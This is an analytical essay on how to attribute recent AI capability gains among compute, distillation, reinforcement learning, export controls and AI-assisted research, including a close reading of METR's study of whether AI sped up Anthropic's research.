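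Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, can make training methods look much more efficient than they are. The small model takes little compute to train, and analysts usually leave out the larger model's share. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with only 3% of the training compute. Counting DistilBERT's compute alone gives a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but training it required BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute.

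The right count depends on how many models share the cost of the larger one. If n small models learn from it, and each costs a fraction s as much to train, then

gain = 1/(s + 1/n).

With s at 3%, the gain is 0.97× for one small model, 7.7× for ten, and close to 33× for very many. (This leaves out the compute used to generate the training text, which would reduce the gain further.)

Distillation explains progress at the frontier less well than it explains catching up, because someone has to train the larger model first. The exception is when a company distills a new model from a larger one of its own. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Suppose a company trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and distills it from a model the size of GPT-4.5, which used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting only the new model's compute would miss 87% of the total and make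 spending on the larger training run look like better algorithms.

Distillation also makes it harder to compare models with and without reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 is the model without reasoning training in one of the pairs above, but DeepSeek had partly trained it on the outputs of an early version of R1. The measured gain from V3 to R1 may therefore be smaller than the full effect of reasoning training.

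### Starting from a small base

Reasoning training was cheap at first. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, DeepSeek spent about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, while leading developers often spent tens of millions to pre-train a single model. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil predicted an acceleration in 2025 partly because developers could quickly expand such small budgets.

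The same fact suggests that the acceleration would be temporary. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, but the same improvement would have taken 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was therefore worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. By Ord's rule for comparing inference with training, that equals a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training compute, or about 3 ECI points.

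This was still a bargain while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total, as the table shows.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× |

OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and released it four months later. Scaling reinforcement learning at that pace would add 9 points a year to the index, about as much as the actual increase, from 6 points a year to 14. But that pace could not continue for long. In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, although Epoch AI thinks the share could have been as low as 10%. Ord expected that the other leading developers could manage perhaps one more tenfold increase.

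After that, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as total training compute. At 5× a year, it would add 2 points a year to the index instead of 9, and the index would rise about 7 points a year instead of 14. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had one tenfold increase left in October 2025, the slowdown should have begun by about spring 2026.

The predicted slowdown to 7 points a year did not happen. In Epoch AI's data, the scores of the six record-setting models from September 2024 to August 2025 rose at 14 points a year, and those of the seven from October 2025 to June 2026 rose at 18. The record in June 2026 was 162.5. At 7 points a year, it would have reached about 165 by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Even if revisions to the index account for three points of that difference, Fable 5.2 still scored six points higher than the slowdown would have produced.

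Time horizons are also evidence against a slowdown. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, roughly six months ahead of that trend, though the tests contain few tasks that long.

Ord may have underestimated how much reinforcement learning would improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that he read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. Developers had a strong reason to look for such savings only once reinforcement learning became expensive.

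Recent gains also didn't always need longer answers. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens (pieces of words) to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same that December, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell by a factor of about three. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on that index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Ord's finding that longer answers accounted for a large share of the gains in early 2025 therefore can't be applied to later models.

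However, the absence of a slowdown doesn't prove that the original boost lasted. Reinforcement learning may have slowed as predicted while larger pre-training runs, new kinds of training task or AI assistance with research took its place. The index would look the same in either case. Distinguishing them would require knowing how much compute each developer used for reinforcement learning in 2026, which none publishes.

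### Dividing the credit

A new method caused most of the jump that came with the first reasoning models. The method added 7 to 13 ECI points with very little extra training compute, whereas the same gain from pre-training would have required a run 6 to 30 times larger. Users had to pay for longer answers to get the full benefit.

The faster pace after the jump owes more to money spent on the method. In the first year, the spending that kept growing was probably on reinforcement learning and the problems and environments it needed. This was a small part of the training budget, so an analyst who looked only at total compute would have seen almost no change while reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold in a few months.

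The separate estimates add up to more than the observed acceleration. Reinforcement learning could account for 9 extra points a year, pre-training compute for up to 4, and whatever improved the other models in 2024 for about 5. The total is up to about 18 points, but the pace rose by only 8. The causes must overlap, and some of the estimates are probably too high. For example, training environments are both purchased data and part of reinforcement learning, so it would not be meaningful to divide the gains between data and reinforcement learning.

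Reasoning training and the money spent on expanding it could therefore explain from 3 to all 8 of the extra points. They would explain 3 if models without reasoning training would have kept gaining 11 points a year, and all 8 if those models would have gone back to gaining 6. The upper half of the range is more likely, because the 11 points include some recovery from the lull after GPT-4 and perhaps some help from reasoning models.

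## Comparing developers with different budgets

Budgets grew as methods and data improved, which makes their effects hard to separate by following the frontier through time. Comparing developers at a single date avoids part of this problem. Companies that release models in the same month have access to the same published techniques, so the effect of a large difference in compute is easier to see. Their private methods may still differ, but with several models from each company, an analyst can estimate how efficient it usually is and separate that from the size of its budget.

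### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made a large comparison of this kind in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ c + period effect + developer effect + model effect.

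Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Models released in the same period share a period effect, and models from the same company share a developer effect. There are three periods, each nine to twelve months long. The model effect is whatever remains. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Any other effect of 0.79 is therefore equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

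The main results seem to conflict until one sees that they answer different questions.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Compute explains 32% | Differences in score among all 809 models |
| Compute explains 80% to 90% | The score of one model at the frontier |
| Efficiency rose 7.5-fold | The compute saved by methods that spread across the field |
| Efficiency varies 41-fold | The gap between a company's more and less efficient models, from the 90th percentile to the 10th |

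Compute explains so little of the variation among all the models partly because many of them share a base model. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard for open models, where 770 entries descend from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally gave each descendant the training data of its base model, so compute can't explain why one descendant of a base model outperforms another. Developer and period effects together explain about another 21% of the variation, and 47% remains unexplained.

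The range of compute is much larger at the frontier. In these data, the best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. That is a difference of 3.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.9 for the shared gain in efficiency and 1.6 for the spread within companies.

The 80% to 90% figure is compute's share of a single model's level of performance. The paper's abstract calls it a share of performance differences, but MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, more accurately calls it a share of performance. Mertens and colleagues break down each model's fitted score separately, attributing 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. Starting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the size of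 a small laboratory experiment, reproduces both figures. Starting from 10²³ FLOP would give 34% and 78%.

Compute accounts for 114% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because it added 2.9 to the log-odds while the total rose by only 2.5. The share exceeds 100% because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards and Llama 2 70B was efficient by Meta's.

None of these figures measures how much of a change in slope a given cause explains. The period effects give only a hint of whether shared methods began to improve faster. Efficiency rose 7.8-fold between the first period and the second, then didn't rise at all in the third, which began in July 2024. Over the whole span, the gain averaged about 3.5× a year. If shared methods for ordinary models had caused the 2024 acceleration, we would expect the largest gain in the third period. But the estimates are imprecise enough to allow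 a gain of about threefold in that period, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models.

### Why 80% to 90% is probably too high

The frontier result depends on a few models whose compute nobody outside the companies knows. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 20 times the estimate based on its chips and training time. At 35% utilisation, even 100,000 chips running for 165 days, the highest values in Epoch AI's ranges, would have delivered about an eighth of the LifeArchitect.ai figure.

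The effect of extra compute is also uncertain. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. The table shows compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 under each assumption.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | 0.79 for each tenfold increase | 0.47 for each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 114% | 68% |
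| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 74% | 44% |

The lower figures may be underestimates, because correcting the compute data would probably raise both coefficients. Compute is still the largest factor in most of these cases, but it no longer accounts for nearly everything.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and still found that compute was the dominant factor. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they put at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure seems to count all 671 billion of the model's parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion for each token, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times lower. With that correction and the same coefficient, compute's share of the improvement from Llama 2 70B falls from about 80% to 25%. The repeated analysis therefore doesn't support the main result. The same mistake would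 help to explain why DeepSeek has the lowest estimated efficiency of the ten major developers.

The starting point also exaggerates the growth of frontier compute. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B and used more than 20 times as much compute. Compute grew only about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold.

Using another test changes the figures less. On MATH Level 5, compute accounts for 75% of the frontier score in the first period and 73% in the last, the shared gain in efficiency is 11-fold, and the spread within companies is 186-fold. Some developers may have trained specifically for mathematics. Frontier progress depends less on compute when the ten reasoning models omitted from the main analysis are included, but compute is still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they cover very little of the period in which developers expanded reasoning training.

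The equation also assumes that a company's efficiency advantage never changes, so a company that discovers a better method in 2024 will appear to have a few unusually good models. There were too few models to estimate how each company's advantage changes over time, and barely enough to estimate a constant advantage for the companies that matter most. For example, OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of small developers, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 550 times.

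The 41-fold spread within companies also partly reflects things other than skill. A mixture-of-experts model looks inefficient if its compute is overcounted, a distilled model looks efficient because the count omits its teacher's compute, and a model built for another purpose may do badly on MMLU-Pro. The regression is good evidence that more compute raises scores and that developers differ a great deal, but weak evidence for the particular share it assigns to any one factor.

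### What DeepSeek's training costs leave out

DeepSeek's release of V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 the following month seemed to weaken the case that compute matters so much, because a developer with little of it had apparently kept up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run), Raschka (2026) calculates that R1 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives a training cost of just $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

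The figure is credible for what it covers. In that time the chips could have performed at most about 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, so training V3 took a third of their peak speed, which is ordinary utilisation. (The larger operation count in the regression would have required six times their peak.)

DeepSeek's reported cost covers only the final training run. Its report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also omits salaries. If DeepSeek's final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research and development compute, the range that Denain and Wu found at three other companies, all of that compute cost $25 million to $58 million. Hourly rental prices also understate what a developer must commit, because it needs access to thousands of chips before it knows which experiments will work.

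The size of DeepSeek's saving depends just as much on the model chosen for comparison. GPT-4.5's final run cost roughly 50 times as much as those of V3 and R1 combined, but GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after R1, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, perhaps three to eight times as much as DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek also benefited from arriving later. If methods improve by 3× to 10× a year, waiting 130 days cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3. A similar test score also need not mean similar usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people did use the Chinese models of mid-2026 for it. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that an efficient developer can come close to the frontier with a small final run, but not that $6 million was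 enough to get there.

### Large budgets without leading models

Meta's Muse Wonder scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although Meta probably has a much larger budget. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in one year, and even a tenth of that would be more than six times Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Meta's score doesn't cover its stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder also scored below a model from Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company.

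Amazon's results are similar. On 3 December 2026, its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

These cases show that capital spending is a poor measure of the compute behind a model. Meta's data centres also run its social networks and advertising, and Amazon rents much of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. Most of the money spent in 2026 was spent too late to help train a model released that October. Muse Wonder may have used less training compute than Fable 5.2, or Meta may have used as much and got less from it. Nobody can tell which without a compute figure for each model. In the regression, Anthropic was an estimated 1.8 times as efficient as Meta, but the difference is far from statistically significant, and the data included only Meta's older Llama models.

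### How far Chinese developers are behind

Chinese developers as a group are a better test, because their shortage of compute is large and has lasted for years. Epoch AI finds that their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, puts the American lead at six to nine months.

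The gap is much smaller on some measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the top models in Stanford's AI Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Artificial Analysis scores from October of 58 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. No open model then improved on its score, so the gap grew by a day every day and reached 93 days by 3 December. Averaging the gap only on release days therefore makes followers look closer than they usually are.

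A lag in months doesn't convert neatly to a gap in points. Epoch AI puts open-weight models four months, or 8 ECI points, behind closed ones since January 2026, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier rises in steps, so a trailing developer can match a frontier model from four months ago and still be far below one released last week.

China has much less compute than the United States by any estimate. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one overall, but only about 3.5 to one between a leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart.

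The accounting model gives a rough estimate of the lag. If a Chinese developer trains with 3.5 times less compute and has equally good methods, it should score about 5 ECI points lower, which is four months of progress at the recent pace. If it also has 3.5 times less compute for research, its methods should be worse. Under the idea production function described earlier, assuming equal staff and returns of 0.96, its methods would settle at about 2.2 times less efficient. The total lag would then be 8 points, or seven months.

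That matches Epoch AI's average, which suggests that a large shortage of compute is compatible with a fairly small gap in capability. But the match is partly luck, because k and the returns to research are so uncertain. Chinese developers could also have less effective research than this and make up the difference by copying.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

American restrictions on chip sales might reveal the effect of compute more directly, because the government imposed them on only some developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) dates the tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China to October 2022. The government strengthened them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

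The usual method would be a difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among Chinese developers) − (change among American developers).

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared language-model projects linked to China with those linked to the United States by counting forks, the copies that programmers make of a software project to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for the Chinese group and by 0.012 for the American group. Subtracting the American change from the Chinese one leaves 0.131 and removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a newly published method. Forks measure interest in open software, not capability, and Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association.

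The method is hard to apply to capability because there is almost no data from before the export controls. Epoch AI's series for the gap begins in 2023, after the first controls. American developers are also an awkward comparison group, since they may have received chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China.

The two groups also differ in ways that have little to do with the controls. Brookings notes that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the annualised AI revenue of six leading Chinese companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. If developers buy compute in proportion to revenue, the difference in revenue could produce a gap of roughly the observed size without any controls. But the controls probably reduced revenue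 too. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

US export controls reduced Chinese developers' access to compute only partly and after a delay. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and DeepSeek used it for V3 and R1. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. Chinese companies could buy it until the rules changed in October 2023, and they could keep using the chips they already had. New models are released 8 to 18 months after the chips are sold, so even a complete halt to sales that month would have begun to affect them only between mid-2024 and spring 2025. R1's success in January 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what the controls could do. The US later loosened the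 policy, when President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Chinese developers had other ways around the restrictions. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, describe Tencent using both restricted chips and permitted H20s, with software that got more out of the weaker ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to detect chips diverted through other countries or to stop a company from renting computing abroad. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion exported to China. At the recorded prices, the difference amounts to 21,000 to 40,000 servers. Stewart considers this consistent with smuggling, though not proof of it.

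Nobody knows how much the controls reduced available compute after accounting for all these routes. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10% to 20% of Chinese capacity, and owners have reason to hide systems that contain smuggled chips.

Jin and colleagues find that Chinese research shifted after 2022 towards methods that save compute. The controls therefore changed algorithms as well as compute, and even with perfect data the capability gap would measure the combined effect. This is the right quantity for judging the policy, but it understates how much compute matters when methods stay the same.

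A comparison within China might work better. Researchers could compare companies that stockpiled chips before a rule change with similar companies that didn't, since both would face the same market for capital and staff, but they would need records of the companies' chip purchases. The controls of late 2026 may be no easier to study, because they coincide with a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If they do, the loss of chips and of access to American models will both be possible causes.

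### When followers copy leaders

One AI developer's spending affects other developers' models, because developers read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and train on one another's outputs. All comparisons between developers rely on the assumption that there is no such effect.

A spillover of this kind makes the leader's research look less valuable than it was. Suppose the research makes the leader four times as efficient, and a follower copies enough of it to become twice as efficient. Comparing the two developers at a single date would then show only a twofold advantage from the research. But without it, the leader's models would need four times as much compute to perform as well, and the follower's would need twice as much.

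A method that everyone copies raises the period effect in the regression, so the 7.5-fold "shared" gain includes discoveries that a few companies paid for. Comparing developers can estimate the direct effect of a larger training run, but it misses much of what research spending contributes to the whole field.

How much Chinese developers copy is in dispute. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, believes they are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites analysts who think distillation is not the only explanation. The copying is also mutual, since Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American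 companies work with Chinese open models.

The size of the gap can't settle the dispute. Under the idea production function, a follower whose budget grows as fast as the leader's stays a constant distance behind even if it copies nothing. A follower that copies everything after seven months also stays a constant distance behind.

If the leaders slowed down, a follower doing its own research would keep advancing and might overtake them, while one that depended on copying would stall as it approached the frontier. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, therefore ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the capabilities that China's own chips, staff and data produce from those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and returning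 researchers. Nobody has measured the two parts, and observing them directly would require a long slowdown among all the leaders.

Spillovers also limit what these comparisons can show about the acceleration of 2024. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model 130 days after o1-preview, and the other leading developers followed within months. Comparing these companies after they had all adopted the method would miss most of its effect.

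## Testing whether AI assistance sped up research at Anthropic

Comparing developers rarely shows why one of them sped up, because they publish little about their research. Anthropic, whose progress sped up in about October 2025, is a partial exception. In 2026 it let METR study its internal records to find out whether Anthropic's own models were speeding up its research. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but other explanations also fit the public data.

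### Anthropic's threshold

The answer matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The policy treats an acceleration as dramatic if the pace of progress doubles and AI automation is a plausible cause. Under the July 2026 version, as Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the first condition once it expects a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. The baseline is the "fastest sustained" earlier rate, so a doubling from an unusually slow period wouldn't count.

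In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by the threshold factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

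The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, were lower. Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5× from the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7× from a Haiku model's card. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

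### The Mythos Preview jump

The acceleration first became noticeable in spring 2026 with Mythos Preview, which scored about 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on AECI. That trend rose by about 15 points a year, so the model was between four and five months ahead of it.

Todd's suggestion that Mythos Preview was simply a much larger model is consistent with leaked information about a new tier of models above Opus. One outside guess, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing, is that its training used around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend for frontier models at that date, so Mythos Preview may have been very large for Anthropic but not unusual for the industry.

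Opus 4.7, a model of ordinary size, was back on the old trend, as that explanation predicts. Its score also makes it harder to attribute Mythos Preview's jump to better algorithms, since Anthropic could have used the same algorithms in both models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that if algorithms explain Mythos Preview, Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.7 with unusually little compute.

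In spring 2026, there was little reason to think that AI assistance had changed Anthropic's pace. One model scored above the old trend, but it was probably much larger than the others, and the next model fell back toward the trend. Several later models would also have to score above the old trend to show a lasting change.

### What METR measured

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

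Scores for unreleased models solve one problem with public data, which is that a developer may hold back a strong model for months. Brinsa reports that METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it. This puts unreleased models on the same timeline as the models Anthropic sold.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of their evidence is a comparison of AECI's slope before and after October 2025.

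| Analysis | AECI slope, against the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

At 1.9×, Anthropic would have made almost two years of progress in one, while at 1.1× there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The newest scores depend most on this assumption because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

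The estimate of 1.4× matters more for attribution. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A third possibility is that other developers had already sped up, so adding their models raises the earlier slope. Anthropic would then have been partly catching up. Epoch AI's index gives a similar ratio for the whole industry. Its records rose at 18 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026, compared with 14 in the year before.

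### How much METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and says other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold could depend on how one reads the second condition. If AI must plausibly account for the whole doubling, METR's central figures are slightly too low.

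For now, AI contributes mostly by helping people. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

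### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not describe the redacted material. This material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

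Readers can therefore partly check the AECI fit, but they cannot check what caused the steeper slope. Cotra notes that the reasons for the 80% figure are missing, and the claim about training compute rests on figures that outsiders cannot see. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher told METR which explanation of the acceleration they favoured, but the published version redacts it and identifies it only as a non-AI factor.

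Redacted evidence can still be strong. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, but its staff have seen far more than their critics and still settled on AI as the main cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

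### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A single jump can make a fitted line steeper even if the underlying pace doesn't change. Suppose Anthropic's models kept improving at 15 points a year, but one change raised the scores of all models from the middle of the year onwards by 5.8 points. If the models were spread evenly over the year, a line fitted to their scores would rise 22 to 24 points a year, depending on whether it had to meet the old trend in October 2025. That is 1.4 to 1.6 times the old slope. A jump the size of Mythos Preview's could therefore produce roughly half of the measured acceleration.

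The public models alone are compatible with this explanation, as Mowshowitz concedes. The unreleased models make it less likely, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend after Mythos Preview. However, two of the unreleased models are probably different versions of released ones, in which case they add little independent evidence. dprkay noticed that each shares a date with a released model and differs from it by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of recent progress.

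When dprkay allowed both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available gave a ratio of 1.69. The fits were made to a published graph, by eye and by an AI assistant, and the error bars on the scores are large. But they suggest that the steady part of the acceleration may be somewhat smaller than METR's figure of 1.9.

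The Opus models' progress is hard to explain by model size alone. Fitted without the Mythos models, their trend now rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. The lines would soon cross if both continued, so one of them must change. Anthropic may be distilling what Mythos models learned into smaller ones, which would let the smaller models catch up quickly, but only for a while. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, since Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line.

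METR's statement about compute doesn't settle the question either. METR is confident that Anthropic's compute did not begin to scale faster, but METR may mean only that the rate of growth did not rise. That would still allow for a one-time jump, in which Anthropic trained one model with five times its usual compute and then resumed its old rate of growth.

### How fast researchers would have to be

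If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

The first step is the earlier result that algorithmic efficiency alone would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

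Next, Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and that each can partly replace the other. Research effort is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. If compute instead has two thirds of the weight, as in the usual estimate from research costs, speeding up efficiency gains 2.5 to 3 times requires labour to become 16 to 27 times as productive. If labour can't replace compute at all, no increase in labour productivity would be enough.

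The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary labour speed-up might be about 10 times, though it could be much more or much less.

One can put numbers on this step with the idea production function. With equal weights for labour and compute, and research budgets growing as they did at OpenAI, research effort normally grows about 2.9× a year, which just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. To keep efficiency improving s times as fast as before for t years, with research compute growing at its usual rate, the labour speed-up has to reach

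(s × 2.9^((s − 1) × t))².

| Speed-up of efficiency growth | Labour speed-up at the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 12× |
| 2.5× | 6× | 31× |
| 3× | 9× | 76× |

Cotra's figure of 10 is near the bottom of this range. The higher figures are hard to believe because they imply that people do more than a month's work every day. AI could be the main cause of a sustained doubling if its contribution is recent, or if efficiency accounted for most of Anthropic's progress even before AI helped. Otherwise, either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than the past growth of research budgets suggests, or another cause contributed to the doubling.

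A tenfold labour speed-up also differs from having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. They could do everything faster, including thinking and talking to one another, but their experiments would still run at the ordinary speed.

### How much faster staff say they are

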